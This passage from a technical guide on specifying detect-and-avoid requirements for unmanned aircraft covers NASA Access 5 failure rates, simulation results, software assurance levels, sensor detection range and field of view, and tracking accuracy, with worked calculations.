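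The multiplication in both cases assumes that the fault is independent of the traffic, which is often untrue of software. A tracker that can hold 35 aircraft and crashes on the 36th fails when traffic is heaviest. A sign error in the logic for overtaking traffic has no effect for months, then affects every overtaking encounter. An assessor should check whether traffic could trigger the fault before multiplying the probabilities.

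Regulators already treat misleading information as more serious than loss of function. TSO-C195c, the FAA's draft equipment order for traffic displays, includes one basic function that helps pilots spot other aircraft. The FAA rates loss of that function as Minor and misleading information from it as Major. F3442's limit on hazardously misleading information is ten times stricter than its limit on loss.

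### The Access 5 rates and their origins

NASA put numbers on the two kinds of bad manoeuvre:

| Event | Suggested rate per flight hour | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance that creates a more hazardous situation | On the order of 1 in 1 million | FAA guidance for small aeroplanes |
| Unnecessary evasion with no failure warning, terminal area | On the order of 1 in 10,000 | Existing commercial systems |
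| Unnecessary evasion with no failure warning, en route | On the order of 1 in 100,000 | Existing commercial systems |

The first number, NASA's limit of 1 in 1 million for hazardous guidance, is the hardest to defend. The FAA's guidance sorts small aeroplanes into four classes, and in the edition NASA used, the limit for a catastrophic failure ranges from 1 in 1 billion for commuter aircraft to 1 in 1 million for the smallest. NASA chose the loosest limit, which fits the project's aim of matching the safety of crewed general aviation, but the aircraft was to fly above 43,000 feet, among business jets and airliners. The classes reflect the risk to people on board the aeroplane being approved, whereas a collision with an unmanned aircraft endangers the people on board the other aircraft. If that aircraft is an airliner, 1 in 1 billion is the natural comparison. The gap is narrower than it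 looks because NASA's limit applies to hazardous guidance and not to actual collisions. But if one such event in ten ended in a collision, the rate would still be 100 times higher than 1 in 1 billion.

NASA gives almost no derivation for its numbers on unnecessary evasion. Its rationale quotes University of Illinois researchers who concluded that no fixed threshold for false alerts is possible, because tolerance depends on workload, trust and setting. NASA then adopts the values of existing systems.

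The rates also constrain one another, because an unnecessary evasion can create a hazard. If unnecessary evasions occur once in 10,000 hours in the terminal area, no more than one in 100 of them may create a hazard if the total is to stay within 1 in 1 million hours. The en route allowance is one in ten, so the condition is stricter around airports, where a needless turn is most likely to meet other traffic. NASA separately limits false alerts to 2% of all alerts, a figure taken from the surveillance requirements of the air traffic system. If the system alerts once in 100 hours, 2% means two false alerts in 10,000 hours, which is twice the terminal limit and 20 times the en route limit. Anyone who copies these values into a requirements document should reconcile them first.

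### What a system does wrong when nothing has failed

The simulations that Serres and colleagues ran at MIT Lincoln Laboratory for the FAA show how much risk remains when every component works. Each run paired one unmanned aircraft with one intruder and passed the intruder's true path through models of the sensors, the tracker, NASA's DAIDALUS alerting software and a remote pilot. The modelled pilot took time to react and to consult a controller, and sometimes turned in the opposite direction to the one advised, as real pilots had done in experiments.

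The team used three ownships: a fast high-altitude type (up to 291 knots), a medium-altitude type (200 knots) and a slow type (110 knots) that climbed at only 500 feet per minute. It flew them through three sets of encounters: one with a controller involved, one without, and one near airports. The main evaluation had 66 scenarios. The intruder never used collision avoidance equipment of its own, and small drones were outside the scope.

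When the system used ground radar, transponder interrogation and ADS-B, risk ratios in the encounters with controller involvement were about 0.1 for the fast aircraft, 0.2 for the medium one and close to 0.4 for the slow one. Most of the remaining risk came from NMACs that the system itself induced. The researchers explain that controllers have already kept most of these pairs slightly apart, so a manoeuvre has more opportunity to turn a miss into a near collision.

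If the aircraft would have one NMAC per 100,000 hours without the system, as in the invented example above, a ratio of 0.2 leaves two per million hours. More than half of those are induced, so the medium-altitude aircraft would exceed NASA's Access 5 limit of 1 in 1 million even if no component failed. The fast aircraft would reach more than half of the limit. A fault tree alone would miss these NMACs, so the induced rate has to include those that the system causes when it is working correctly.

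Other results show how small a degradation can matter:

- Near airports, one extra second of delay (five instead of four) raised the risk ratio by about 60%.
- When the ground radar's vertical errors reached three or four times the default values, the risk ratio in encounters with controller involvement went above 1, so the aircraft would have been safer without the system.
- Adding TCAS generally helped the two faster aircraft but made the slow one worse, probably because TCAS only advises climbs and descents.
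- Adding ADS-B with altitude in 100-foot steps to an airborne radar and transponder interrogation increased the risk ratio, because the combined track became jumpier.

Each of these can become a requirement. For example, the team found that when the vertical error was four times the default, restricting the aircraft to turns reduced the risk in encounters without controller involvement. A designer could therefore require the software to stop recommending climbs and descents once the estimated vertical error passes a set value. In many designs, this would be a derived requirement.

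The absolute ratios should be read with some caution because they assume minimum performance and the newer of the two trackers had faults. It sometimes kept selecting the airborne radar after the intruder had left the radar's view, so the avoidance software acted on an extrapolated track. The team returned to the older tracker for all the final runs with that radar. The standard has also changed. According to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA releases TSOs for detect and avoid and air-to-air radar systems*, the FAA's equipment orders since February 2026 incorporate DO-365C Change 1, so an applicant who cites the earlier results has to show that they still apply.

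### Level A or level B

If the software commands the flight controls directly, which Access 5 ruled out, a wrong output turns the aircraft the wrong way within about a second, and the remote pilot has little chance to stop it. In the Lincoln Laboratory model, pilots took an average of eight seconds to begin their first manoeuvre after a warning, and they relied on the same tracks as the software.

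NASA's document treats an induced collision as a catastrophic event, which is a better reading than rating a wrong manoeuvre Hazardous and stopping at level B. An assessor might choose the lower rating because the FAA's severity scale, which the Lincoln Laboratory team used, rates an NMAC as Hazardous and only an actual collision as Catastrophic. Fewer than one NMAC in ten is a collision, but that makes a collision less probable without making it less severe.

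The system's architecture provides a sounder argument for a lower assurance level. Under SAE's ARP4754 guidance, a single item whose error could cause a catastrophic failure needs level A. If the failure would require errors in two independent items, the developer may build one to level A and the other to at least level C, or both to level B. The second item could be a monitor that blocks any command to bank too steeply, descend too low or turn towards known traffic. The two items are independent only if no single fault can defeat both, which is why the FAA's guidance for transport aeroplanes specifically addresses single failures and common causes.

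That condition is difficult to meet in a DAA system. If the monitor gets its traffic data from the same tracker as the avoidance software, a false track causes errors in both, so the tracker remains a single item that needs level A. A second sensor doesn't solve this if both sensors feed one tracker, as they did in the tracker problems at Lincoln Laboratory. To claim level B, the developer needs a monitor with its own source of tracks, and preferably separate requirements and a separate team.

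Level B has only two fewer objectives than level A, although level A requires an independent check for 12 more objectives and has stricter test coverage. Level A is the right starting point for a large unmanned aircraft that shares airspace with airliners and uses one computer to track traffic, decide how to avoid it and command the maneuver. Level B is defensible if an independent monitor sits between that computer and the controls.

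The 20 kg delivery drone is a harder case because no rule specifies its assurance level. *Regulatory Frameworks and Development Standards for Civilian Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Aniculaesei, 2026) found that European drone rules and the international drone standards it reviewed set no development assurance levels, unlike avionics standards. F3442 limits misleading information for Class 2 to 1 in 10,000 hours. That limit lies between Minor and Major on the scale for large aircraft, which suggests level C or D. Yet a collision with a crop duster could kill its pilot, and ASTM defines the death of a flight crew member as catastrophic. The low rate of encounters over farmland may justify the lighter level, but the operator has to make that argument explicitly and get the authority's agreement before writing the HLRs.

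## Specifying detection range and field of regard

The first of NASA's seven functions is to detect traffic within a surveillance volume, so the next task is to specify how far that volume extends and in which directions. It must be large enough to give the system time to act, because no later function can recover lost time, but covering too large a volume may require a radar too heavy for the aircraft to carry. NASA gave values for the horizontal and vertical angles but left the detection range as "TBD".

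### Turning reaction time into range

The required range is the distance the two aircraft close while the system reacts, plus the distance they close while the ownship manoeuvres:

$$R = v_c\,(t_\text{detect} + t_\text{track} + t_\text{decide} + t_\text{command} + t_\text{respond}) + d_\text{manoeuvre}$$

Here $v_c$ is the closing speed. With knots and seconds, dividing the first term by 3,600 gives nautical miles (1.85 km each).

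NASA used a 12.5-second timeline for the reaction time of a pilot on board. The right-hand column shows what changes without an onboard pilot.

| Step | Pilot on board | Unmanned aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 0.1 s | Up to one sensor update, about 1 s |
| Track | 1.0 s | At least 2 s, for three detections a second apart |
| Identify collision potential | 5.0 s | A fraction of a second in software |
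| Decide | 4.0 s | A fraction of a second in software, or several seconds for a remote pilot |
| Initiate the turn | 2.4 s | Similar, plus any data-link delay |

NASA admits that the timeline has a weak basis. Its team found the timeline in an FAA advisory circular and an Air Force base's leaflet, but never found the original source. They traced it only as far as a textbook that gives a range of 5.0 to 12.5 seconds for two jets closing at 1,100 miles per hour, and alludes to a military source without naming a test. According to another FAA leaflet, a pilot needs at least 10 seconds, including the aircraft's response. NASA chose 12.5 seconds as the most conservative of these values, but its document describes the figure as the typical time in one place and as the most that pilots need in another. A detection range based on a typical time would be too short for any pilot who takes longer.

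The 12.5 seconds also don't include data link delays. Suppose, for illustration, that a satellite link takes one second each way. If tracks travel down to a remote pilot and the command travels back up, the link adds two seconds, during which aircraft closing at 450 knots get another quarter of a nautical mile closer. A designer should therefore set a time limit for each step and measure how long the step takes, because the total for a human pilot is a poor guide to a system whose delays occur in different steps.

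### Two worked ranges

A 200-knot ownship and a 250-knot intruder meeting head-on close at 450 knots, so they cover 450 × 12.5 / 3,600 = 1.56 nautical miles in the 12.5 seconds before the turn begins. NASA's trade-off tables imply that the turn needs another 0.94 miles to miss the intruder by 500 feet, which is only just outside an NMAC. The total is 2.5 miles.

The 20 kg delivery drone flies at 50 knots. If a light aircraft approaches head-on at 120 knots, the closing speed is 170 knots, and the gap shrinks by 0.59 miles in the same 12.5 seconds. The drone must then stay at least 2,000 feet away, the well-clear distance in F3442. To do this by turning 90 degrees at 7 degrees per second and then flying straight, it must start the turn when the light aircraft is 1.13 miles away. The required detection range is therefore 1.72 miles, about two thirds of which is for the manoeuvre.

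| Time before the turn begins | 200-knot ownship, 250-knot intruder, 500 ft miss | 50-knot drone, 120-knot intruder, 2,000 ft miss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s (software decides and commands) | 1.56 nmi | 1.36 nmi |
| 12.5 s (NASA's human timeline) | 2.50 nmi | 1.72 nmi |
| 25 s (remote pilot consults a controller) | 4.06 nmi | 2.31 nmi |

Automating the decision reduces the required detection range much less for the drone than for the fast aircraft, because a slow aircraft takes a long time to get out of the way however early it starts to maneuver. Both columns are optimistic, since they assume the ownship banks instantly and the intruder flies straight.

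The assumed intruder speed matters as much as the reaction time. If the drone meets a 170-knot aircraft, the 12.5-second detection range rises from 1.72 to 2.26 miles. Jack, Hardy and Hoffler use 170 knots in *Analysis of Influence of UAS Speed Range and Turn Performance* because 95% of non-cooperative aircraft fly no faster. A requirement should state the assumed intruder speed so that a reviewer can see which aircraft it leaves out.

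Jack and his co-authors also simulated the manoeuvre distance without any reaction time. Under the older well-clear definition of 4,000 feet and 35 seconds, a 100-knot ownship had to begin a turn of 3 degrees per second at 3.57 miles. Turning four times as fast only reduced this to 3.12 miles. Changing the definition of well clear reduces the required range more. In *Sensitivity Analysis of Detect and Avoid Well Clear Parameter Variations*, Hardy, Jack and Hoffler found that dropping the 35-second threshold but keeping the 4,000-foot distance cut the smallest workable range at any ownship speed from 3.38 to 2.43 miles. The US standards committee later adopted a definition for non-cooperative intruders with no time threshold and a radius of 2,200 feet.

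NASA's table for horizontal manoeuvres needs correcting before anyone reuses it. It adds 8,430 feet of range for every ten seconds of processing, whatever the intruder's speed, but that figure is right only for a 300-knot intruder meeting the 200-knot ownship. For a 400-knot intruder and 40 seconds of processing, the table gives 41,315 feet, which is about 6,800 feet too short. The companion table for climbs and descents scales the distance correctly.

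### Azimuth and the overtaking aircraft

NASA requires the sensors to cover at least 110 degrees to either side of the flight path. The figure comes from ICAO's right-of-way rules, under which an aircraft that approaches within 70 degrees of another's tail is overtaking and must give way. The ownship may have to give way to aircraft in the remaining directions, which extend 180 − 70 = 110 degrees to either side of the nose. An FAA leaflet for pilots says that looking 60 degrees to each side catches the vast majority of conflicting aircraft.

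Neither number describes where a collision can come from. Two aircraft that fly straight at constant speed collide only if each sees the other at a constant bearing. For that to happen, their speeds across the line joining them must be equal:

$$v_o \sin\beta = v_i \sin\alpha$$

Here $v_o$ and $v_i$ are the speeds of the ownship and the intruder, $\beta$ is the intruder's bearing from the ownship's nose, and $\alpha$ is the angle between the intruder's path and the line joining the two aircraft. Since $\sin\alpha$ can't exceed 1, an intruder slower than the ownship can be on a collision course only if it lies within $\arcsin(v_i/v_o)$ of the nose. For a 200-knot ownship and a 100-knot intruder, this limit is 30 degrees. The leaflet's 60 degrees are enough if the intruder flies at no more than 87% of the ownship's speed.

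If the intruder is faster, the formula sets no limit, and a collision can come from any direction, including directly behind. Nearly every crewed aeroplane is faster than the delivery drone. If headings are spread evenly, about one in six collision courses between the 50-knot drone and a 120-knot aircraft begins outside the 110-degree arc.

In those encounters the drone relies on the overtaking pilot to see it and turn. Wu and Jack (2021), in *Detect-and-Avoid Surveillance Range Requirements for Electro-Optical/Infra-Red Sensors*, accept this for larger unmanned aircraft because the intruder is responsible for avoiding an aircraft with the right of way. The argument fails for a small drone because F3442 assumes that the pilot won't see it. An applicant with a slow, small drone should specify all-round coverage or show that the remaining risk is acceptable. An ADS-B receiver provides all-round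 coverage against aircraft that broadcast. For other aircraft, a rear-facing sensor can have a shorter range, because a 120-knot aircraft directly behind the drone closes at only 70 knots.

### Elevation and what a bank does to it

NASA's vertical requirement is 15 degrees above and below the flight path. The argument starts from climb performance: general aviation aircraft typically climb at 1,000 to 1,500 feet per minute, at angles of less than 15 degrees. But a sensor has to look towards the intruder, and the intruder's climb angle is not the direction in which it appears. For a level ownship on a collision course with a climbing or descending aircraft directly ahead or behind, the elevation is

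$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\text{vertical speed}}{\text{horizontal closing speed}}\right)$$

NASA worked two head-on cases with a 200-knot ownship and a 100-knot intruder. An intruder climbing at 1,500 feet per minute has a vertical speed of 14.8 knots, which gives an angle of 2.8 degrees at a closing speed of about 300 knots. At 6,000 feet per minute, which NASA calls rather unlikely, the vertical speed is 59.3 knots and the same calculation gives 11.2 degrees, not NASA's 11.9. NASA's figure is correct only if the intruder flies 100 knots along its climb path, which reduces its horizontal speed to 80.6 knots and the closing speed to 280.6. A tester would need to know this to reproduce the published value.

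Both cases fit within 15 degrees, but NASA's overtaking case does not. When the two aircraft fly in the same direction at the same speed, the horizontal closing speed is zero and the intruder is directly above or below, at 90 degrees. NASA reports this result but still concludes that 15 degrees is sufficient. Even when the speeds differ, an intruder that climbs or descends at 1,500 feet per minute lies outside the 15-degree limit whenever the horizontal closing speed is below about 55 knots.

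Wu and Jack defend the same 15-degree limit differently. They assume that the unmanned aircraft flies like an aeroplane, at 40 knots or more, and consider an intruder too unlikely to approach from a steeper angle to affect safety. They are right to consider how often such encounters happen, but they give no figure. Their argument also doesn't cover a multirotor drone that hovers or descends vertically to deliver a parcel, because a sensor with that limit would not detect a helicopter descending on the drone from overhead.

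The requirement must also name the reference axis for these angles. NASA measures them from the flight path, but a sensor bolted to the airframe moves with it. If a slow aircraft flies with its nose 8 degrees above its path, a sensor with limits of ±15 degrees from the fuselage axis covers from 7 degrees below the path to 23 degrees above it. Crosswind similarly shifts azimuth coverage measured from the ground track.

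Banking has a larger effect. When the aircraft banks by an angle $\phi$, traffic at its own altitude and at bearing $\beta$ appears $\arcsin(\sin\beta\,\sin\phi)$ above or below the plane of a fixed sensor. In a 30-degree bank, a ±15-degree sensor therefore covers traffic at that altitude only within 31 degrees of the nose. The delivery drone must bank about 18 degrees to turn at 7 degrees per second, which limits this coverage to within 58 degrees of the nose. If it turns away from an aircraft ahead, it loses sight of that aircraft about two thirds of the way through a 90-degree turn.

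NASA has a separate guideline that a manoeuvre, and the attitude change it causes, must not degrade the system. A fixed sensor with a ±15-degree vertical field can't meet it. The designer can stabilise the sensor, widen its vertical field by the maximum bank angle, or require the tracker to hold the intruder's track until the wings are level. Each option changes the requirements for a different component, so the designer has to choose before specifying the sensor.

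### Detection probability, update rate and false detections

Sensors can miss aircraft inside their detection volume. NASA wants at least 95% of the traffic there to be tracked, a figure taken from TCAS. It assumes that a track needs three detections in a row. If each scan detects the aircraft with probability $p$ and the scans are independent, then $p^3$ must be at least 0.95, so $p$ must be at least about 98.3%.

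That is demanding. NASA cites work by the Air Force Research Laboratory and a contractor that put a detection rate comparable to a pilot's at 90%. Under the rule of three in a row, 90% per scan yields a track after the first three scans only 73% of the time. A rule that accepts any three detections out of five yields one 99% of the time:

$$\binom{5}{3}0.9^3\,0.1^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.9^4\,0.1 + 0.9^5 = 0.991$$

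Some of the gain comes from waiting longer. Five scans also allow three chances to get three detections in a row, which raises the probability of meeting the stricter rule to 87%. At one scan per second and a closing speed of 450 knots, the aircraft get a quarter of a nautical mile closer during the two extra scans, so a requirement on track probability also needs a time limit.

Independence between scans is a weak assumption for both rules. A radar misses an aircraft on several consecutive scans when the aircraft flies in front of ground clutter, and a camera does so when the aircraft is in line with the sun. An intruder's own fuselage can block its transponder for as long as it holds its heading. In the extreme case, the sensor detects nine aircraft in ten on every scan and never detects the tenth. The average detection rate is still 90% per scan, but either rule produces a track on exactly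 90% of the aircraft, because no rule for combining scans can recover an aircraft the sensor never detects. That is higher than the rate calculated for the stricter rule under independence, and lower than the rate calculated for the looser one.

Testers should therefore measure the share of encounters in which the system establishes a track before the intruder reaches the required range, and report it separately by aircraft type, bearing and background. A detection rate averaged over all scans does not show whether the sensor missed some aircraft entirely. It also includes easy detections at close range, when the aircraft looks largest and the warning comes too late.

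NASA took its minimum update rate of one detection per second from TCAS, which varies the interval at random between 0.8 and 1.2 seconds so that replies meant for other equipment don't build up into false tracks. NASA allows one second for tracking, but tracking needs three detections, so it can't be done in that time at one update per second. NASA acknowledges this and expects the software to recover the time in the later steps. A faster sensor shortens the wait, but looks a tenth of a second apart are even less independent than looks a second apart.

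NASA recommends a false detection rate "on the order of 1%" but doesn't say what the percentage is of. If it means 1% of all detections, a system that detects 35 aircraft once a second would produce about 1,260 false detections an hour. If it means the chance of a false detection at a given spot on each scan, the number of false tracks depends heavily on the track rule. If errors are independent, the probability of three false detections in a row at that spot is one in a million, while the probability of three out of five is about ten in a million. The looser rule that compensated for the weak sensor therefore produces about ten times as many false tracks. In practice, persistent errors such as radio reflections off terrain are more troublesome, because they recur on every scan and satisfy either rule.

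### What the radar and camera standards require

For non-cooperative traffic above the small-drone category, the US standards already contain this derivation, in DO-366 for radar and DO-387 for visible-light and infrared cameras. Both use the 110-degree and 15-degree limits. They allow 25 seconds of reaction time, twice NASA's human timeline, because the remote pilot is expected to consult a controller. Wu and Jack divide this into at least 15 seconds of early alert, to allow for that conversation, and then up to 10 seconds to respond to an urgent warning.

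The first radar standard called for a detection range of about 8 miles (Wu, 2018, *UAS Missions with Low Cost, Size, Weight, and Power (C-SWaP) Sensors*). Few small aircraft can carry such a radar, so the committee divided the requirement into classes by ownship speed. The current edition, DO-366B, dates from March 2025, and the FAA signed the matching equipment order, TSO-C212a, on 24 February 2026 (RTCA, 2026, *FAA Status Report*). The draft order's 18-month transition suggests that the FAA will stop accepting applications under the old order in August 2027, although Unmanned Airspace reported that date as the new order's expiry.

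The table combines ownship assumptions from the FAA's draft order, *Air-to-Air Radar (ATAR) for Traffic Surveillance* (2025), with head-on ranges from the committee's supporting studies. The ranges for classes A1 and A2 are 2019 working values from McDonough's *DO-366 Appendix-C&D Update with Consideration for New A2 RDR Values*, and an applicant should check them against DO-366B. The A3 and camera ranges come from Wu and Jack. Small intruders (such as a glider) fly at up to 100 knots, medium ones (such as a Cessna 172) at up to 130, and large ones (such as a Beechcraft B200) at up to 170.

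| Sensor | Ownship speed | Turn rate | Range for small / medium / large intruders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar class A1 | 100–291 knots | 1.5°/s | 4.9 / 5.2 / 5.7 nmi |
| Radar class A2 | 40–200 knots | 3°/s | 3.6 / 3.9 / 4.4 nmi |
| Radar class A3 | 40–110 knots | 7°/s | 2.57 / 2.93 / 3.42 nmi |
| Camera (DO-387) | 40–110 knots | 7°/s | 2.4 / 2.8 / 3.4 nmi |

The draft also has two B classes for use with ACAS Xu. Class B2 normally assumes a 10-second delay. In NASA's (2019) candidate values for a small radar, cutting the delay from 25 seconds to 10 reduced the detection range for small intruders from 2.45 miles to 1.63. The manoeuvre alone accounted for up to 1.24 of the 1.63 miles, so even an instant decision could not have reduced the range much further.

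Both standards allow shorter ranges towards the side, where aircraft close more slowly. In McDonough's working values for the two faster classes, the range at 90 to 110 degrees is 17% to 42% of the range ahead. Because the values change in steps at 30, 60 and 90 degrees, an intruder can enter the coverage from the side when it is already well inside the longer range. McDonough tested whether a 15-second delay in forming a track would matter in such cases. The delay left too little time in 18 of about 80,000 simulated losses of well clear for the fast class, and in 52 of about 48,000 for the medium class.

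The camera ranges partly reflect the limits of the technology. Wu and Jack first calculated the same ranges as for class A3, but camera specialists considered the head-on values hard to achieve, especially for small intruders. The committee shortened the head-on ranges slightly and lengthened the side ranges to compensate. To test the change, Wu and Jack simulated about 80,000 encounters, of which some 20,000 triggered an alert. The share of these with 14 seconds or less of early alert rose from 30% to 32% overall, but from 24% to 34% for small intruders within 30 degrees of the nose.

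So in about a third of alerted encounters, the pilot may not have time to consult a controller. Wu and Jack maintain that this doesn't reduce safety, because pilots in earlier studies kept their distance even when the early alert was short or missing. *UAS Pilot Performance Comparisons with Different Low Size, Weight and Power Sensor Ranges* (Monk, Keeler and colleagues, 2020) found that this stops being true at shorter sensor ranges. Nine military drone pilots flew a simulated RQ-7 Shadow with sensor ranges of 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 miles. Every NMAC and nearly every loss of well clear occurred at the two shorter ranges. The camera standard's 2.4 miles for small intruders falls between 2.0 miles, where NMACs occurred, and 2.5 miles, where none did, but nine pilots are too few to locate the boundary precisely.

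### Small sensors and the delivery drone

These standards offer little direct guidance for the delivery drone. RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards (MOPS) for Electro-Optical/Infrared (EO/IR) Sensor Systems* (DO-387, 2021) excludes small drones that operate below 400 feet from its scope. The drone also has no controller to consult in uncontrolled airspace, so the main reason for the 25 seconds does not apply. Its designer has to derive a detection range from the drone's own speed, turn rate and reaction time.

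In simulations in ASSURE's *A18 Final Report* (2021), the sensor's range and field of view had the greatest effect on whether the unmanned aircraft stayed well clear. Update rate and latency mattered less, and the fineness of its angular measurements mattered least. These results indicate that a limited weight allowance is best used to improve range and field of view.

Echodyne's *EchoFlight Airborne DAA Radar* (2023) describes an available radar built for drones, with a range of more than 2 km (1.08 nautical miles) against a Cessna and a horizontal field of 120 degrees. Two units side by side would cover the 220 degrees that the standards require, and all-round coverage would take three. These are the manufacturer's own figures, and they don't include the probability of detection at that distance.

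If the drone has a usable track only within 2 km, it can't stay 2,000 feet from a 120-knot aircraft met head-on, because the turn alone needs 1.13 miles. Missing the same aircraft by 500 feet takes only 0.48 miles, and the 12.5-second reaction time brings the total to 1.07 miles, just within range. A radar with this range could therefore help the drone meet F3442's limit on NMACs but still miss its well-clear requirement. The 2023 edition requires the drone to prevent at least half of the losses of well clear with non-broadcasting aircraft, and most of those it prevents would have to involve slower aircraft or encounters that need only a slight turn.

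## Specifying tracking and threat ranking

Tracking is the second of NASA's seven functions. The tracking software, or tracker, gives the later functions a position and velocity for each aircraft. Those functions have little other input, so a tracking error affects every later decision.

### From detections to a track

The tracker first checks whether each new detection belongs to an existing track, a step called association. This is easy when the intruder transmits an identity code. For a radar, the usual method is to predict each tracked aircraft's current position and assign the detection to the nearest prediction. If two aircraft cross, the nearest prediction may be the wrong one, and both tracks then show a turn that neither aircraft made.

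Next, a filter combines the prediction with the measurement. Lombaerts, Shish and colleagues, in *Adaptive Multi-Sensor Fusion Based Object Tracking for Autonomous Urban Air Mobility Operations*, describe the common choice, a Kalman filter. Its state $x$ holds three position coordinates and three velocity coordinates. At each update, the filter moves the old state forward at constant velocity to get a prediction $\hat{x}_k$, works out what the sensor should measure if the prediction is right, $h(\hat{x}_k)$, and corrects the prediction by part of the difference from the actual measurement $z_k$:

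$$x_k = \hat{x}_k + W\,[z_k - h(\hat{x}_k)]$$

The gain $W$ sets how much weight the filter gives the measurement. If the predicted range is 10,000 feet, the measured range is 10,100 feet and the gain for range is 0.3, the new estimate is 10,030 feet. A low gain smooths out noise but makes the track lag when the intruder turns. Lombaerts and colleagues saw a small lag of this kind and considered it acceptable for their two simulated air taxis.

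The tracker confirms a track after a set number of detections, such as NASA's three in a row. If detections stop, it can coast, moving the track forward on prediction alone, and it deletes the track if detections do not resume. Coasting bridges a missed scan, but it assumes the intruder flies straight. An aircraft at 120 knots that starts a turn of 3 degrees per second is about 130 feet from its predicted position after 5 seconds and 525 feet after 10. A coasting limit of 10 seconds therefore allows an error larger than the radius of an NMAC.

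Deleting a track can cause the system to end an avoidance manoeuvre too early. In NASA's flow, the system ends the manoeuvre when no tracked aircraft poses a threat. A drone with a fixed sensor can lose sight of an intruder while banking to avoid it. If the tracker then deletes the track, the intruder drops off the threat list, and the system may end the turn while the intruder is still there. The requirements should state that losing a track does not count as being clear of the aircraft.

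### Merging several sensors

When two sensors detect the same aircraft, the tracker must recognise that the two tracks belong to one aircraft and decide which data to use. Katz and colleagues explain that ACAS X runs a filter for each source, matches the tracks by aircraft identity or, failing that, by distance, and passes on the data from the best source. The FAA's reference tracker works similarly. Ghatas, Jack and colleagues (2017) report in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Minimum Operational Performance Standards End-to-End Verification and Validation* that it picks the track with the smallest estimated error and extrapolates it to a common one-second clock. The alternative is to feed every measurement into one filter, as Lombaerts and colleagues do.

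Their sensor figures show why a designer would want to combine radar and camera data. The radar has a typical error of 3.25 metres in range but 1 degree in azimuth and 3 degrees in elevation, which at 2 km means 35 metres sideways and 105 metres vertically. The camera's angular error is about 0.009 degrees, or 0.3 metres at that distance, but it measures no range. Combining the two keeps the radar's range measurement and the camera's angular accuracy, but it also lets one faulty sensor corrupt the combined track. Lombaerts and colleagues limit this with validity flags in the gain, which remove a sensor's influence when it drops out or delivers invalid data. Another part of the system has to recognise that the data are invalid.

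Both approaches need a common time and frame of reference. Ghatas and colleagues allow up to 0.4 seconds of uncorrected delay in ADS-B reports, during which a 250-knot aircraft moves about 170 feet. If the tracker compares that report with a current radar position, it may count one aircraft as two. A project described in the FAA's *UAS BAA Call 005 Final Report Sagetech ND* fed ADS-B, onboard radar and ground radar into the ACAS X tracker. Its objectives included controlling errors in converting between the sensors' reference frames and continuously checking non-cooperative tracks by comparing sensors.

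### What a tracking requirement must fix

The Access 5 team supported its one-line tracking requirement with more detailed guidelines, some of which have values:

| Property | Access 5 value | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic tracked | At least 95% | By what time or range |
| Capacity | At least 35 aircraft at once | What to do with the 36th |
| False tracks | At most 1.2% of tracks | Whether to count tracks or their duration |
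| Accuracy | Sufficient to detect threats without nuisance alerts | Any number |
| Confidence in a track | TBD | The value and how to calculate it |
| Time to establish a track | TBD | The value |
| Behaviour when detections stop | No guideline | Coasting limit, warning and deletion rule |

The tracking capacity comes from Skywatch, a certified traffic advisory system that tracks 35 aircraft and displays the eight greatest threats. NASA judged this capacity more than sufficient for the sparse traffic above 43,000 feet. Near a busy airport, an applicant would have to estimate the traffic and also specify what happens when the list is full. Dropping the lowest-ranked threat is safer than ignoring the newest arrival, because the newest arrival may be the most dangerous aircraft, although ignoring it is the simplest rule to program.

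NASA took its 1.2% limit on false tracks from the TCAS standard, which divides the total duration of false tracks by the total duration of real ones. NASA's guideline counts tracks instead. Suppose a system forms 100 real tracks lasting a minute each and 10 false ones lasting five seconds each. By duration, the false-track rate is 50 seconds in 6,000, or 0.8%, which passes. By count, it is 10 in 110, or 9%, which fails. The standard also allows 1.2% only for older transponders, and no false tracks for the newer Mode S type. NASA chose the looser figure because unmanned aircraft don't have to carry Mode S, but false tracks depend on the replies received from other aircraft.

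*Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) reuses the Access 5 tracking requirement and adds another: the system must verify the integrity and accuracy of sensor data before using them. This fills a gap, but a tester can't check it as worded. Software can't directly measure a sensor's accuracy in flight, but it can reject a message with a bad checksum, a position that implies an impossible speed, or a radar track that disagrees with a second sensor by more than a stated distance. The requirement should specify the checks and what the tracker does when one fails.

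### How velocity errors move the closest approach

Accuracy is the most serious omission, and velocity accuracy matters more than position accuracy. In a straight-line prediction, a 100-foot position error stays at 100 feet, but a velocity error adds more position error with every second of look-ahead. If the estimated sideways velocity is wrong by 10 knots, or 16.9 feet per second, the predicted miss distance 35 seconds ahead can shift by about 590 feet. This exceeds the 500-foot NMAC radius, so the tracker could predict that an aircraft on a collision course will pass outside it.

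A new track is much less accurate than that. If a tracker fits a straight line through $n$ positions taken $\Delta t$ seconds apart, each with an independent sideways error of $\sigma_x$, the typical error in sideways velocity is

$$\sigma_v = \frac{\sigma_x}{\Delta t}\sqrt{\frac{12}{n(n^2-1)}}$$

For the 35-metre error of the radar above and one detection per second, this gives 48 knots after three detections, 21 knots after five and 9 knots after nine. The calculation holds the distance at 2 km, although the error shrinks somewhat as the intruder approaches. Three detections may be enough to show that an aircraft exists, but they give almost no information about how far away it will pass. The same requirement therefore has to cover both the time to establish a track and its accuracy, for example by limiting the typical sideways velocity error to 10 knots nine seconds after the first detection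 at 2 km.

More averaging cannot remove an error that hardly changes during an encounter. In the ADS-B model that Ghatas and colleagues used, the typical velocity error is 4 metres per second and persists for minutes. Over 35 seconds, it moves the predicted position by 140 metres (460 feet).

NASA's guideline on detection accuracy offers little protection. It says detection should be at least as accurate as that of TCAS, whose root-mean-square bearing error can reach 9 degrees, not counting installation errors. At 3 nautical miles, that is a lateral error of about 2,850 feet. TCAS can work with such poor bearings because it advises only climbs and descents, but a system that turns to avoid traffic needs much more accurate ones.

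The direction of the error also matters. An error across the line between the aircraft changes the predicted miss distance, while an error along that line mainly changes the predicted time. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (Callari, Kamon and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera-based system at Amazon Prime Air that measures direction well and distance poorly. A Doppler radar ordinarily has the opposite weakness. The requirement should set a separate accuracy figure for each direction, because a single figure would be too loose for one of them.

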